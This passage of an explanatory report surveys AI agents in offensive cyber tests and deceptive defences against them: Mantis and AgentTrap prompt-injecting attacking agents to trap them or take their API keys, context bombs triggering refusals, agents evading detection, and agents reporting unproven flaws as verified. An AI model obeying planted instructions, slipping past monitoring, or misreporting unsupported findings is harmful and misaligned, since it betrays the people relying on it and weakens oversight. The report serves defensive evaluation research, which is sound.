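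NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in these models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. That is a fair conclusion, since Zero Energy followed good practice that many organisations do not match. But the test does not estimate the risk to any particular organisation, and it cannot show which of the range's defences were worth having.

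### AgentCyberRange and its defended networks

In June 2026, researchers at Fudan University published *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a test that includes some of the opposition missing from Zero Energy. It has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total, and a separate set of 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The software that runs the tests is called CAGE but is unrelated to the CAGE Challenges.

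Only 43 of the 156 machines are on a route through one of the networks, and the other 113 are decoys. Some networks also contain honeypots or antivirus software that blocks suspicious files. In a few, a simulated defender reacts to signs of intrusion such as repeated failed logins. Some machines restart periodically, so an intruder without a lasting foothold loses access.

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and harness, three times each. The agents received only an entry point, and had up to 500 steps and two hours for each internal network. They had up to 150 steps for the web applications.

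| Model | Web flaws exploited | Internal network tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

These scores are averages over the three attempts. GPT-5.5 completed 43.9% of the internal tasks in at least one attempt. This figure is more relevant to a network's owner, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. Claude Opus 4.7's score for the internal networks excludes 12 runs in which it refused to continue.

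The average also hides large differences between networks. In some, the best agents took over nearly everything, while in others they got no further than the entry point. The same agent's results could also vary widely between runs on the same network. In one run, GPT-5.5 used a standard attack toolkit and failed to break into a service, but in another it wrote its own exploit and succeeded.

The tests differ too much for the contrast between 31.7% here and 100% on Zero Energy to be evidence that honeypots and antivirus software work. OpenAI's models improved considerably between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the time limits were very different. All twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy succeeded, but the fastest took more than five hours. The same runs would have had a success rate of 0% under AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit and about 50% under a limit of 15.4 hours.

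Liu and colleagues also gave the agents hints, which helps distinguish defences that block an attacker from those that only hide a weakness. In the web tests, telling agents which pages contained flaws raised success by as much as 21.8 percentage points. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six away. It missed the deeper flaws largely because it never got that far, and a more patient attacker might reach them.

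Information alone helped the agents less on the internal networks. A map of the network helped several agents very little. When the researchers also named the specific weaknesses, GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%, but it still failed more than half of the tasks. It had to combine several steps across different machines, and a mistake in any of them could end the attack. Agents also spent many steps on machines with nothing to exploit, which suggests that the decoys slowed them down.

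### Checking success and counting alarms

CAGE checks for a real effect because an agent's claim that it has broken in is weak evidence. To test whether an agent can read a database, for example, CAGE places a random string there, which the agent's exploit has to retrieve. CAGE then checks that the exploit used the page named in the reference answer, so that an agent gets no credit for a different flaw of the same type. On the internal networks, it looks for marker files on each machine. Tasks that call for full control require a marker in a folder reserved for the administrator, which distinguishes full control from an ordinary user's access.

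These checks make false successes unlikely, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can miss partial progress and valid attacks by another route. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI, that might let an attacker take control of the service. The flaw was not on the list of reference answers, so it did not add to the agent's score. This scoring is sensible in a benchmark that ranks attackers on the same tasks. But for an owner who wants to know whether the software is safe, an unexpected way in matters as much as an expected one, so a test of a defence has to count every confirmed break-in, including those its designers did not anticipate.

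When antivirus software removed a malicious file, agents could alter the file and quickly regain access, so blocking known files was often not enough. But the agents repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs, either of which could have exposed them to a security team. Honeypots can also mislead an agent about what it has found.

The main scores do not reflect this noise because they count only completed tasks. An agent that sets off a honeypot while taking over a machine gets the same credit as one that does it silently, unless the alarm leads the simulated defender to stop the attack. This makes the defences look weaker than they might be in a company with a working SOC. It would make little difference in a company where nobody reads the alerts, which can happen when most alerts are false alarms. To tell these cases apart, evaluators would need to record when the first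 alert appeared and how far the agent had got by then.

### Breaking in and staying hidden

The security company Irregular scores these two abilities separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation carried out with OpenAI, includes 22 short challenges in three areas: attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading detection.

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
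|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in the first two areas but was essentially no better at evasion than its predecessor. Irregular also reports that it solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, so the two it never solved must both have been evasion challenges. Its 52% average on evasion includes those two and is based on only part of a small set. With so few challenges, the one-point difference from its predecessor is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between 52% on evasion and 100% in the other areas is probably real.

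A lack of feedback is a likely reason for that gap, and it also helps explain why agents do badly in open-ended log searches. An agent can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but it often cannot see whether a monitoring system has recorded its actions. The noisy agents in AgentCyberRange fit this explanation, though neither evaluation tested it directly.

A low evasion score is encouraging for a defender because most intrusions offer several chances to notice them. If an attack gave the defender five independent chances and the agent avoided notice each time with a probability of 52%, it would go completely undetected in about 4% of attacks (0.52⁵ ≈ 0.04). The real figure would probably be higher, because a method that escapes one monitoring tool may well escape the next. Detection also helps only if somebody recognises the alert and acts on it in time, so an agent with a perfect attack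 score and a mediocre evasion score is still dangerous to a network like Zero Energy, which had no team to respond.

Irregular's larger test, FrontierCyber, has models attack current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular concludes that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI tested the same model on a network that AISI calls hardened, and the model took over the network in every completed run.

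The two findings are compatible because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Zero Energy was carefully designed, but it had an open path past its outer defences and lacked some protections. Difficulty labels are also unreliable. Irregular sorted its challenges in advance by expected difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges labelled hard and only 30% of those labelled medium. If specialists can misjudge which systems will withstand attack, an owner's confidence in a network is a poor substitute for testing it.

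### Testing each control separately

Zero Energy's result shows that one agent could take over one network, as AISI had configured it, in all 12 completed runs, but not what any of the defences contributed. For example, the separate administrator workstation may have added ten hours to the median attack or nothing at all, so the result can't help a company decide whether to buy one. To measure what a defence contributes, an evaluator has to run the same attack with and without it.

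ExploitGym made this kind of comparison by doing runs with and without standard protections. A comparison on a whole network could reveal more, as in this invented example with 12 runs for each setup.

| Setup | Successful attacks | Median time to success | Runs that raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both controls on | 7 of 12 | 30 hours | 11 of 12 |
| Administrator workstation removed | 12 of 12 | 14 hours | 11 of 12 |
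| Endpoint protection removed | 7 of 12 | 29 hours | 2 of 12 |

The workstation stopped some attacks and doubled the length of the rest. Endpoint protection stopped none but provided nearly all the warning, so it would be valuable to a company with a SOC but close to worthless without one. The first row alone would suggest that neither control is worth much, because most attacks still succeed.

Twelve runs per setup can reveal only large effects. If the workstation made no difference, a gap as wide as 12 against 7 would still appear about 4% of the time, just below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A gap of 12 against 8 would appear about 9% of the time, which is above the threshold. The time an attack takes is often a more sensitive measure, because it can change even when every attack succeeds. More runs would also help, and twelve cost only about $2,000 in model usage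 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, although building a realistic copy of the network can cost far more.

Some tools already support this kind of experiment. Stormbreaker, from the US Department of Energy, lets users change one or more parts of a test, such as the agent's tools or its environment, and measure the effect. It can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. This would help with a range like Zero Energy, where the success rate is perfect and so can't show whether one defence is better than another.

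Removing one control at a time can still mislead when either of two controls would stop the attack on its own. Removing just one changes nothing, so an owner might conclude that both are unnecessary. The evaluator needs to test at least one setup with both removed to discover that the network needs one of them.

As in tests of live defence, the evaluator also has to measure the disruption each control causes. Running the same setups with ordinary users and no attacker would show how much legitimate work the control blocks and how many false alarms it adds.

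## Defences that mislead or stop AI attackers

The honeypots and decoy machines in AgentCyberRange slow AI attackers down, but defenders have long used such traps against people too. Since 2024, researchers have also built defences aimed at the language model that directs an attack. Many use target-side deception, in which the attacked system returns false or misleading responses. These defences can make an agent fail without fixing any of the weaknesses it was looking for, so its failure is weaker evidence that the network is secure.

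### Why a target can influence its attacker

An agent attacking a network usually starts with almost no information about it. It scans a machine, reads the reply, chooses an action and reads the result. The target's owner can change nearly everything the agent reads, and the agent can't ignore the replies because it needs them to find weaknesses and to tell whether an attack has worked. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) treats the replies as a channel through which a defender can steer the attacking model.

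Human intruders also depend on the target's replies. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human red-teamers. It concludes that deception works on both, but for different reasons. One difference may be that models do not always avoid traps they recognise. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the same team in which agents kept acting on traps they had already identified.

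Misdirection and delay are two of the four effects a defence of this kind can have. Misdirection draws the agent towards something worthless or away from something valuable, for example by making a vulnerable server look like a trap. Delay keeps the agent busy. *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports tests that the security company Tracebit ran on a cloud account, in which one added obstacle raised GLM 5.3's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31. The model still reached an objective in all ten runs, so the obstacle slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

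Detection relies on decoys, often called canaries, that legitimate users have no reason to touch and that raise an alert when an intruder reads or uses them. Tracebit reports that across 951 attack runs, canaries gave a warning before the attacker's first critical action 95.9% of the time, with a median lead of 8 minutes. A defence can also stop the attack, either because the model refuses to continue or because the agent wrongly concludes that nothing is left to attack. Unlike delay and detection, this helps even when nobody is monitoring the network.

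### Mantis

Pasquini and colleagues built Mantis, an early defence of this kind. It runs a fake service that looks easy to break into. Mantis adds a prompt injection to the service's response only after a break-in, which the researchers treat as evidence of hostile intent. In the passive version, the injected text leads the agent into an endless set of fake folders, where it wastes time and money. In the active version, the text gets the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's computer.

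Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three open-source attacking agents. All three ran on GPT-4o, and two also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each pairing of agent and model attacked each of three training machines, all rated "very easy", ten times. The agents captured the flag in 134 of 150 runs (89%) without a defence, and in less than 3% with Mantis. The researchers report that Mantis trapped the agent or took over its computer in 95.4% of attacks.

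Easy targets were a sensible choice, because a defence deserves no credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. On two harder machines, the best of the three agents failed every time without any defence, so those machines could not show whether Mantis prevented anything. But the researchers compared Mantis only with no defence. They did not test the decoy service without the injected text, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the decoy alone. When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent had bungled its attack on the decoy and moved on to the real service without receiving the injected text.

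### Cloak, Honey, Trap

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 defensive techniques. Most work without prompt injection, mainly by planting false but plausible information where an attacking agent is likely to read it. The researchers put such material into 4,233 versions of files, web pages and other items, and showed them to three attacking agents running on four models. The techniques worked 55–68% of the time on average, depending on the model. For many of them, though, a technique counted as working if the false information entered the agent's notes, which does not guarantee that an attack would fail.

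A second experiment tested whole attacks. The researchers ran PentestGPT, an open-source attacking agent, on GPT-4o against each of 11 CTF machines, three times with ten traps planted in the machine and three times without. The agent broke into the machines in 14 of the 33 runs without traps and in none of the 33 with them. The researchers claim a 100% success rate in protecting the 11 machines, but the agent never broke into four of them even without the traps. The result for the other seven is still strong, since the agent broke into them in 14 of 21 runs without traps and in none with them.

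Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tried adding prompt injection to their techniques. This helped in a few cases but generally made the techniques less effective, often because the model recognised an attempt at manipulation. This suggests that plain misinformation may remain useful for longer than prompt injection as developers get better at blocking injected instructions.

An attacker who knows about the traps can try to avoid them. The researchers tested several countermeasures with GPT-4o and recorded how often the traps still worked and how often the agent mistook harmless information for a trap.

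| Attacker's countermeasure | Traps that worked | Harmless items flagged as traps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | – |
| Examples of similar traps | 74.0% | 8.1% |
| Majority vote of several detectors | 14.2% | 25.1% |
| Instructions describing the traps | 1.0% | 94.1% |

When the agent's instructions described the traps, the agent fell for almost none of them, but it also distrusted nearly everything else, so it could hardly have carried out an attack. The majority vote is a more serious threat to the defence, because the agent avoided most traps while still trusting three-quarters of the harmless information. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues respond that an agent with a 14.2% chance of falling for each trap has a 78% chance of falling for at least one of ten traps. That calculation assumes the traps are independent, but an agent that recognises one trap will probably recognise others like it,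 so the real figure is likely to be lower.

### Deception that adapts to the agent

The traps in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* stay the same however the agent reacts, but *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) describes a honeypot that changes its responses during the attack. It sits on a page of a web application that ordinary users have no reason to visit. When an agent finds the page, a language model writes replies that fit the real application. The early replies reveal little, but if the agent keeps probing, later ones suggest more strongly that the agent has found a weakness. Eventually, the honeypot tries to get the agent to reveal the API key it uses to access its own language model.

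The researchers tested eight publicly available agents with two models each, and ran each agent-model pair three times under every defence. The application also had a real weakness on a separate page.

| Defence | Real weakness exploited | API key captured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) | – |
| One fixed deceptive response | 44 of 48 (91.7%) | 0 of 48 |
| Changing responses, with the key requested after three interactions | 43 of 48 (89.6%) | 5 of 48 |
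| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 (79.2%) | 9 of 48 |

AgentTrap helped, but most attacks still succeeded. The data also do not establish that adapting to the agent works better than a fixed response, because a gap of 44 to 38 would arise by chance about one time in seven.

Most of the benefit came from a few combinations of agent and model. Two agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash account for six of the ten attacks that failed against AgentTrap. Two others, AIDA and Claude Code, ran on Claude models and succeeded in all 12 of their runs. Records of those runs show that the models recognised the request for the key as a trap. Another agent, Strix, was safe from the trap because it ran its attack tools in an isolated environment with no access to the key. The effects of agent and model are generally hard to separate because no agent ran on both Claude and DeepSeek models.

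An agent that stops pursuing AgentTrap's bait can still reach the real weakness. Roh and colleagues blocked that route by combining decoys with a copy of the application. Their system watches for signs of an attack, such as the use of a planted fake password. Once it confirms an attacker, it silently sends all of that attacker's later requests to the copy.

The researchers tested the system on 40 web applications with known critical flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of the real applications without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026, compromised 20 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. The researchers had designed the decoys using these applications and observations of Claude Opus 4.8, so the results could overstate how well the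 defence works. But on 20 applications not used in the design, the defence also reduced ARTEX's successes from 15 to none.

These results are much better than AgentTrap's, though the two tests are too different to compare directly. Better results would be expected because confirmed attackers lose access to the real target. The remaining danger is an attack that succeeds before the system identifies the attacker. In a real deployment, an attacker might also be able to start again by changing its address or session.

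### Context bombing

A defender can also stop an agent by triggering its model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse requests on certain dangerous or forbidden subjects, and some providers also block such material automatically. The defender plants a short text on one of these subjects where an intruder is likely to find it, a technique Tracebit calls context bombing. When the agent reads the text, its model refuses to continue or the provider ends the session.

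Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) reports 152 runs by five models in a cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Each agent started with low privileges. Some runs used a clean cloud account, and the others used one that was identical except for one decoy secret containing the text.

| Result | Clean account | With the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
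| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Also secured a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs in the clean account and in none of the runs with the text. The decoy was also a canary, and every run that completed an attack path set off its alert, so the defender would have been warned even when the text failed to stop the agent.

The security writer Bruce Schneier writes in *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) that a context bomb works only on a model that has safeguards, and he expects more attackers to run models without safeguards on their own computers. Tracebit acknowledges that it has not tested such models. Even among models with safeguards, the subject that caused a refusal differed between developers, so a defender has to either guess which models attackers will use or plant several texts.

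In its October study, Tracebit tested nine techniques that mislead or delay an agent and left out runs that ended in a refusal, which partly answers Schneier. The company has since extended the term "context bomb" to cover these techniques. The baseline included ordinary canaries, so the comparison shows what the new techniques added. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent reached at least one objective within two hours.

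| Attacking model | Ordinary canaries only | All nine techniques added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus and GLM 5.3 | 31 of 31 | 13 of 30 |

GPT-6 Astra had 8 of those 13 successes, in only ten runs. Tracebit also says that more capable models have been harder to deceive. The techniques still raised GPT-6 Astra's average time per run from 9 minutes to 81, and its average cost from $5.55 to $21.77. No run with the techniques in place reached an objective in the first five minutes, while 41 of the 71 baseline runs did. Against the best attackers, the main benefit may therefore be that a security team has more time to respond.

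Tracebit sells canaries and is adding these techniques to its products, so it has an interest in good results. The tests used only one cloud account, with about ten runs for each combination of model and setup.

### What a failed attack shows

A testing agent's failure is evidence that a network is secure only if the network blocked the attack. The agent may also fail because it followed false information and never tried a route that was open, or because its model refused to continue.

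The ARTEX runs show that a simple count of failed attacks can mislead. Roh and colleagues checked both the real application and the copy. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX found a real flaw and wrote a working exploit for it, but used the exploit on the copy and left the real application intact. Someone who checked only the real application would have recorded a failed attack and might have assumed that the flaw was gone. Reading ARTEX's report would not necessarily have corrected the mistake, since ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 planned runs with deception.

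Deception can also keep an agent from trying. When Tracebit used only one of its techniques, planting false information that made real targets look like traps, the four models in the first row of the table reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs. Some agents stopped early and left exploitable targets untouched. An owner who ran the test with DeepSeek and saw every run fail could easily conclude that the account was secure, even though GPT-6 Astra would probably have got in.

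The tests in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* assume that nobody steps in when the AI agent gets stuck, but a human operator could read the agent's log, notice that it is looping and restart it with better instructions. An attacker could also respond to a refusal by switching to a model without safeguards, and could do either of these things without finding a new weakness in the network.

Published benchmarks rarely make these distinctions. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* and found that pass-or-fail scores still dominate. They argue that these scores don't show whether an agent succeeded through real skill or by adapting to the test environment. The scores also don't show why an agent failed.

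As with other controls, it helps to test the agent with the deceptive defences on and again with them off. If the agent fails either way, the network's other defences may be strong, or the agent may be weak. If it succeeds only when they are off, the network still has the weakness and only the deception is protecting it. That protection may be valuable, particularly while the owner is waiting for a patch, but the owner needs to know not to rely on it for long. The record of each run can also help explain a failure by showing whether the model refused and whether the agent ever tried to exploit the real weakness.

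### Objections and replies

These defences arguably depend too much on particular models. The experiments with Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* used models that are now old, and the strongest models in the AgentTrap and Tracebit tests often got past the deception. Roh and colleagues also cite research showing that suitable instructions can make agents good at spotting honeypots.

Supporters reply that an attacking agent will always have to act on information it cannot fully check, and that a defence can be useful without being perfect. Pasquini and colleagues point out that automated attacks become slower and more expensive if attackers have to supervise their agents. The results support using deception as an extra layer of protection, because planting false information takes little effort and even GPT-6 Astra lost more than an hour to it. However, they do not justify leaving a known weakness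 unrepaired just because an agent failed to find it.

Another objection is that these traps can harm authorised testers. *Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) showed that a malicious server can take control of an AI security tool sent to examine it. *Counteroffensive AI*, a talk at the security conference TROOPERS, describes how testing agents hand over login details after reading planted content. Responding only after a break-in, as Mantis does, doesn't solve this problem, because authorised testers break in too.

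The owner can switch the traps off for a test or warn the tester, but neither step helps if an outsider planted the content. The talk therefore recommends giving testing agents accounts used for nothing else and changing the passwords right after the test. The kind of isolation that protected Strix's key would limit the damage further.

A company's own AI agents might also read a planted text and stop working. Tracebit suggests choosing texts that affect only models the company does not use, but a company that uses Claude would then have to leave out the text that stops Claude, and would lose that protection against attackers who use Claude. Tracebit also notes that an agent doing routine work is less likely than an intruder to read every secret in an account.

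Striking back raises the most serious legal doubts. The active version of Mantis takes over the computer the attack comes from, and AgentTrap captures one of the attacker's credentials. Intruders often work through hijacked machines, so a counterattack could hit another victim. It could also hit an authorised tester. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical concerns and ran their experiments only on isolated systems. They also note that a careful attacker can isolate the agent's computer so that taking it over achieves little.

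The Mantis results give defenders little reason to take the legal risk of taking over an attacker's computer. Attackers succeeded in 5 of 150 runs (3.3%) against the passive version, which traps the attacking agent, and in 6 of 300 (2%) against the active version, which takes over the agent's computer. Trapping the agent therefore protected the target almost as well.

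## Checking whether an AI testing tool can be fooled by its target

Most tests of deceptive defences measure whether an attack fails, but someone who uses a testing agent to find weaknesses needs to know whether its report is reliable. An agent that is fooled by a false reply may omit a real flaw or include one it never proved, and the report can look equally convincing either way.

*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) directly measures whether a target can fool an AI testing tool. It runs the same agent against the same target with true replies and with altered ones, then checks whether the evidence supports what the agent reports.

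### One attack, two sets of replies

The target is Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online shop for security training. It comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The agent reaches the shop only through a proxy, a program that relays messages between them. The researchers keep the model, instructions, tools and limits the same within each pair of runs, and reset the shop before every run.

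In one run, the proxy passes on every reply unchanged. In the other, it forwards the agent's request and edits certain replies after the shop has acted on it. The flaw is still there and the attack still works, but the edits affect three kinds of evidence that the agent sees.

| Flaw | What the agent sees instead of the evidence | Replies altered | Route to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop treats text typed by a visitor as part of a database command (SQL injection) | A failed login or an empty search result | Every one that matches the rule | An equivalent request in a form the rule does not cover |
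| A user can open another user's shopping basket | An empty basket that appears to be the user's own | The first two | A third try, or a check from the other user's account |
| The token that identifies a user after login contains a scrambled copy of the password | A working token without the password data | The first one | Another login |

Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues checked that each way of finding the truth worked. If none had worked, no tester could have succeeded, so a failure would not have been evidence about the agent.

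The agents' instructions warned them to treat everything from the target as untrusted, and not to accept or reject a finding based only on claims in its output. They had up to 40 tool calls and 40 minutes per run, or 70 calls and 50 minutes for the basket.

### Scoring a grounded finding

A run scores only if it produces a grounded finding, meaning that the agent obtained evidence of the chosen flaw, its report presents the flaw as verified, and the record of the run supports that claim. In this invented example, one model makes 15 runs on one flaw.

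| Runs | Evidence obtained | Reported as verified | Record supports the report | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| 2 | Yes | No | – | 0 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| 3 | No | No | – | 0 |

The model obtained the evidence in nine of 15 runs but gets credit for only seven, a rate of 46.7%. In the other two of those nine, it left the flaw out of the report or listed it only as a suspicion. These two runs score zero because the owner has only the report, and would have no good reason to repair the flaw.

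Three other runs score zero even though their claim happens to be true. The flaw exists in every run, so if a true claim were enough to score, an agent that always claimed to have found the flaw would get a perfect score. On a system without the flaw, every such claim would be a false alarm.

*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a language model matches the agent's reported findings to a list of known flaws. This measures how many of the known flaws the agent reports, but it would give full credit to the three lucky claims, so it is a poor way to tell whether a deceptive target has fooled the agent.

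### What happened when the replies were false

Chen and colleagues tested five models in the same harness: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7 Max, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model made 15 pairs of runs on each flaw, for 450 runs in total. The table gives the number of runs with a grounded finding.

| Flaw | True replies | Altered replies |
|---|---|---|
| Access to another user's basket | 34 of 75 (45.3%) | 30 of 75 (40.0%) |
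| Password data in the token | 63 of 75 (84.0%) | 44 of 75 (58.7%) |
| SQL injection | 33 of 75 (44.0%) | 0 of 75 |

The difference for the basket could easily be due to chance, and GLM-5.2 did slightly better with altered replies. In one run, Qwen3.7 Max requested another user's basket and received what looked like its own. It first labeled this a serious flaw, then noted that the contents had not changed and suggested that a protection mechanism might be the cause. It then requested a third user's basket, received an unaltered reply and reported the flaw correctly.

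The altered token reduced grounded findings more, mostly for GPT-5.5 (from 11 to 3) and Qwen3.7 Max (from 15 to 8). Agents that obtained the evidence nearly always used it. Of the 45 runs that obtained a token with the password data, 44 ended in a supported report. The other 30 runs never obtained the evidence.

For SQL injection, no model produced a grounded finding. The agents took a median of 14 more actions than in the paired runs with true replies, and they repeated themselves more. In 19 of the 75 runs, they tried a substantially different approach, such as another kind of request or another part of the shop, but none of these recovered the evidence. Anyone who judged the agents by how thorough their testing seemed would have rated the misled ones higher.

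One of those runs also shows why the record of a run has to support what the tool reports. Qwen3.7 Max proved the flaw in a run of 63 actions when it received true replies. When the replies were altered, it took 85 actions and then reported a "verified" SQL injection because a search containing a wildcard character had returned results. The flaw was real, but those search results were not evidence of it. A developer who checked the claim could reasonably have dismissed it and left the shop vulnerable.

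In 22 pairs of runs, the agent proved the flaw when it received true replies but failed each time in the other run, where it met an altered reply. Chen and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 twice as long in a separate set of 18 pairs, but the extra time didn't help. It reported SQL injection in the search form in 15 of the runs with true replies and in none of the other runs, although the judges could not classify three of those other runs. More tool calls might have helped.

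The proxy altered every matching reply for SQL injection but only one or two for the other flaws, so an agent could recover from those by trying again or logging in a second time. The results therefore do not show that SQL injection is easier to hide, since permanent deception might have reduced all three rates to zero. Agents often got past a brief deception, but none found the narrow way around the lasting one. A real defender has no reason to stop after two replies, so the SQL injection result may be the better guide to what a determined target could do. It is unclear whether human testers would have done better.

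The rates with true replies are also low for two of the flaws, partly because only the chosen flaw counts. An agent that spent its time proving a different weakness in how the shop controls access to data would score zero on the basket task.

### How reliable the scores are

A program checked the logs to determine whether an agent had obtained the evidence. Two language-model judges then read each report, without knowing which model wrote it or whether the replies were altered. They decided whether the report presented the flaw as verified and whether the record supported it. They agreed fully on 416 of the 450 reports, and a third judge settled the other 34. Kappa was about 0.90 for each question, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

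All the judges ran on GLM-5.2, so their agreement shows that the judging was consistent but not that it was correct. GLM-5.2 was also one of the models under test. The human check is more reassuring, because a security expert reviewed all 450 reports under the same blind conditions. The final scores use the labels from that review.

Every run used the same application, Juice Shop, which is the study's main limitation. OWASP documents Juice Shop's flaws publicly, so a model may have kept looking because it expected to find them. On an unfamiliar system, it might accept a failed login sooner. The study also covers only three flaws, and all five models date from mid-2026 or earlier. For these reasons, its percentages can't be applied to other tools and targets.

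The method applies to other settings better than the numbers do. A company could plant a known flaw in a copy of its application, put a similar proxy in front of the copy, and check whether its testing agent still reports the flaw with good evidence.

### How often models obey planted text

The altered replies in ATOBench give the agent false information about the target but contain no instructions, unlike prompt injections, which plant instructions meant to change what the agent does. A model could ignore every planted instruction and still be misled by a reply that falsely reports a failed login, so the two weaknesses need separate tests.

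The security company Gray Swan AI ran a large public competition to test prompt injection, together with several AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models working as agents on tasks such as email, coding and web forms. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

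These rates are per attempt, which makes the models look safer than they would be against someone who keeps trying. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. On the other hand, the participants could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would usually have to guess. They also chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results.

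Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, transferred best, succeeding 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on weaker models seldom transferred to stronger ones. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need protections in the surrounding system in addition to training models to resist injection.

Newer models resist such attacks much better than older ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of attacks from the Gray Swan competitions work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then show that the problem is not solved, using an automated attacker in which up to 16 agents share notes and revise their attempts after each failure. They tested it on 100 scenarios with up to 320 attempts each.

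| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted for all 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 1 |

The attacking agents in all of these tests ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Agents running on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash did not break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts. As with tests of a network, a good result applies only to the attacker used.

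The scenarios measure danger only indirectly, because the planted text asked for a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a health reading, and a model might well refuse a harmful one. The researchers also switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models. But the results are still a strong reason not to rely on the model alone when building a testing agent on one of the last three models in the table.

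### Why injection tests need variety

An adaptive attacker can still leave weaknesses untested if it keeps using the same few techniques. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) argues that a test should also report how many different techniques worked, because a real attacker needs only one. It cites a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker focused on one technique.

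The paper's own tool, AutoPI, works through a catalogue of 34 techniques, writes an attack for each variant and revises those that fail. Against the small open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI broke 42.9% of scenarios, while a competing tool called CtH broke 84.1% with the same amount of computing. But AutoPI's successful attacks used 31 of the 34 techniques. CtH's used 21, even in a longer run, and the most varied competing tool's used 22. A developer who tested only with CtH would get a better idea of how often the model fails, but would miss some of the ways it can fail.

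This matters for repairs as well as measurement, because developers train models on the attacks that testers find. Damianakis and Psounis describe a study in which researchers trained a model on additional attacks that mostly followed two patterns. The success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The case for varied tests is stronger than the evidence that AutoPI is the best attacker. AutoPI leads in variety partly because the catalogue that guides its attacks is also the one Damianakis and Psounis use to count techniques. When each tool is judged on the same number of successful attacks, that lead shrinks to about 23 techniques against 20 for the most varied rival. The paper also claims that AutoPI's success rate is at least 20% higher than its rivals', which against Claude Haiku 5.5 means breaking 6 of 97 scenarios instead of 5.

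### Safeguards for testing agents

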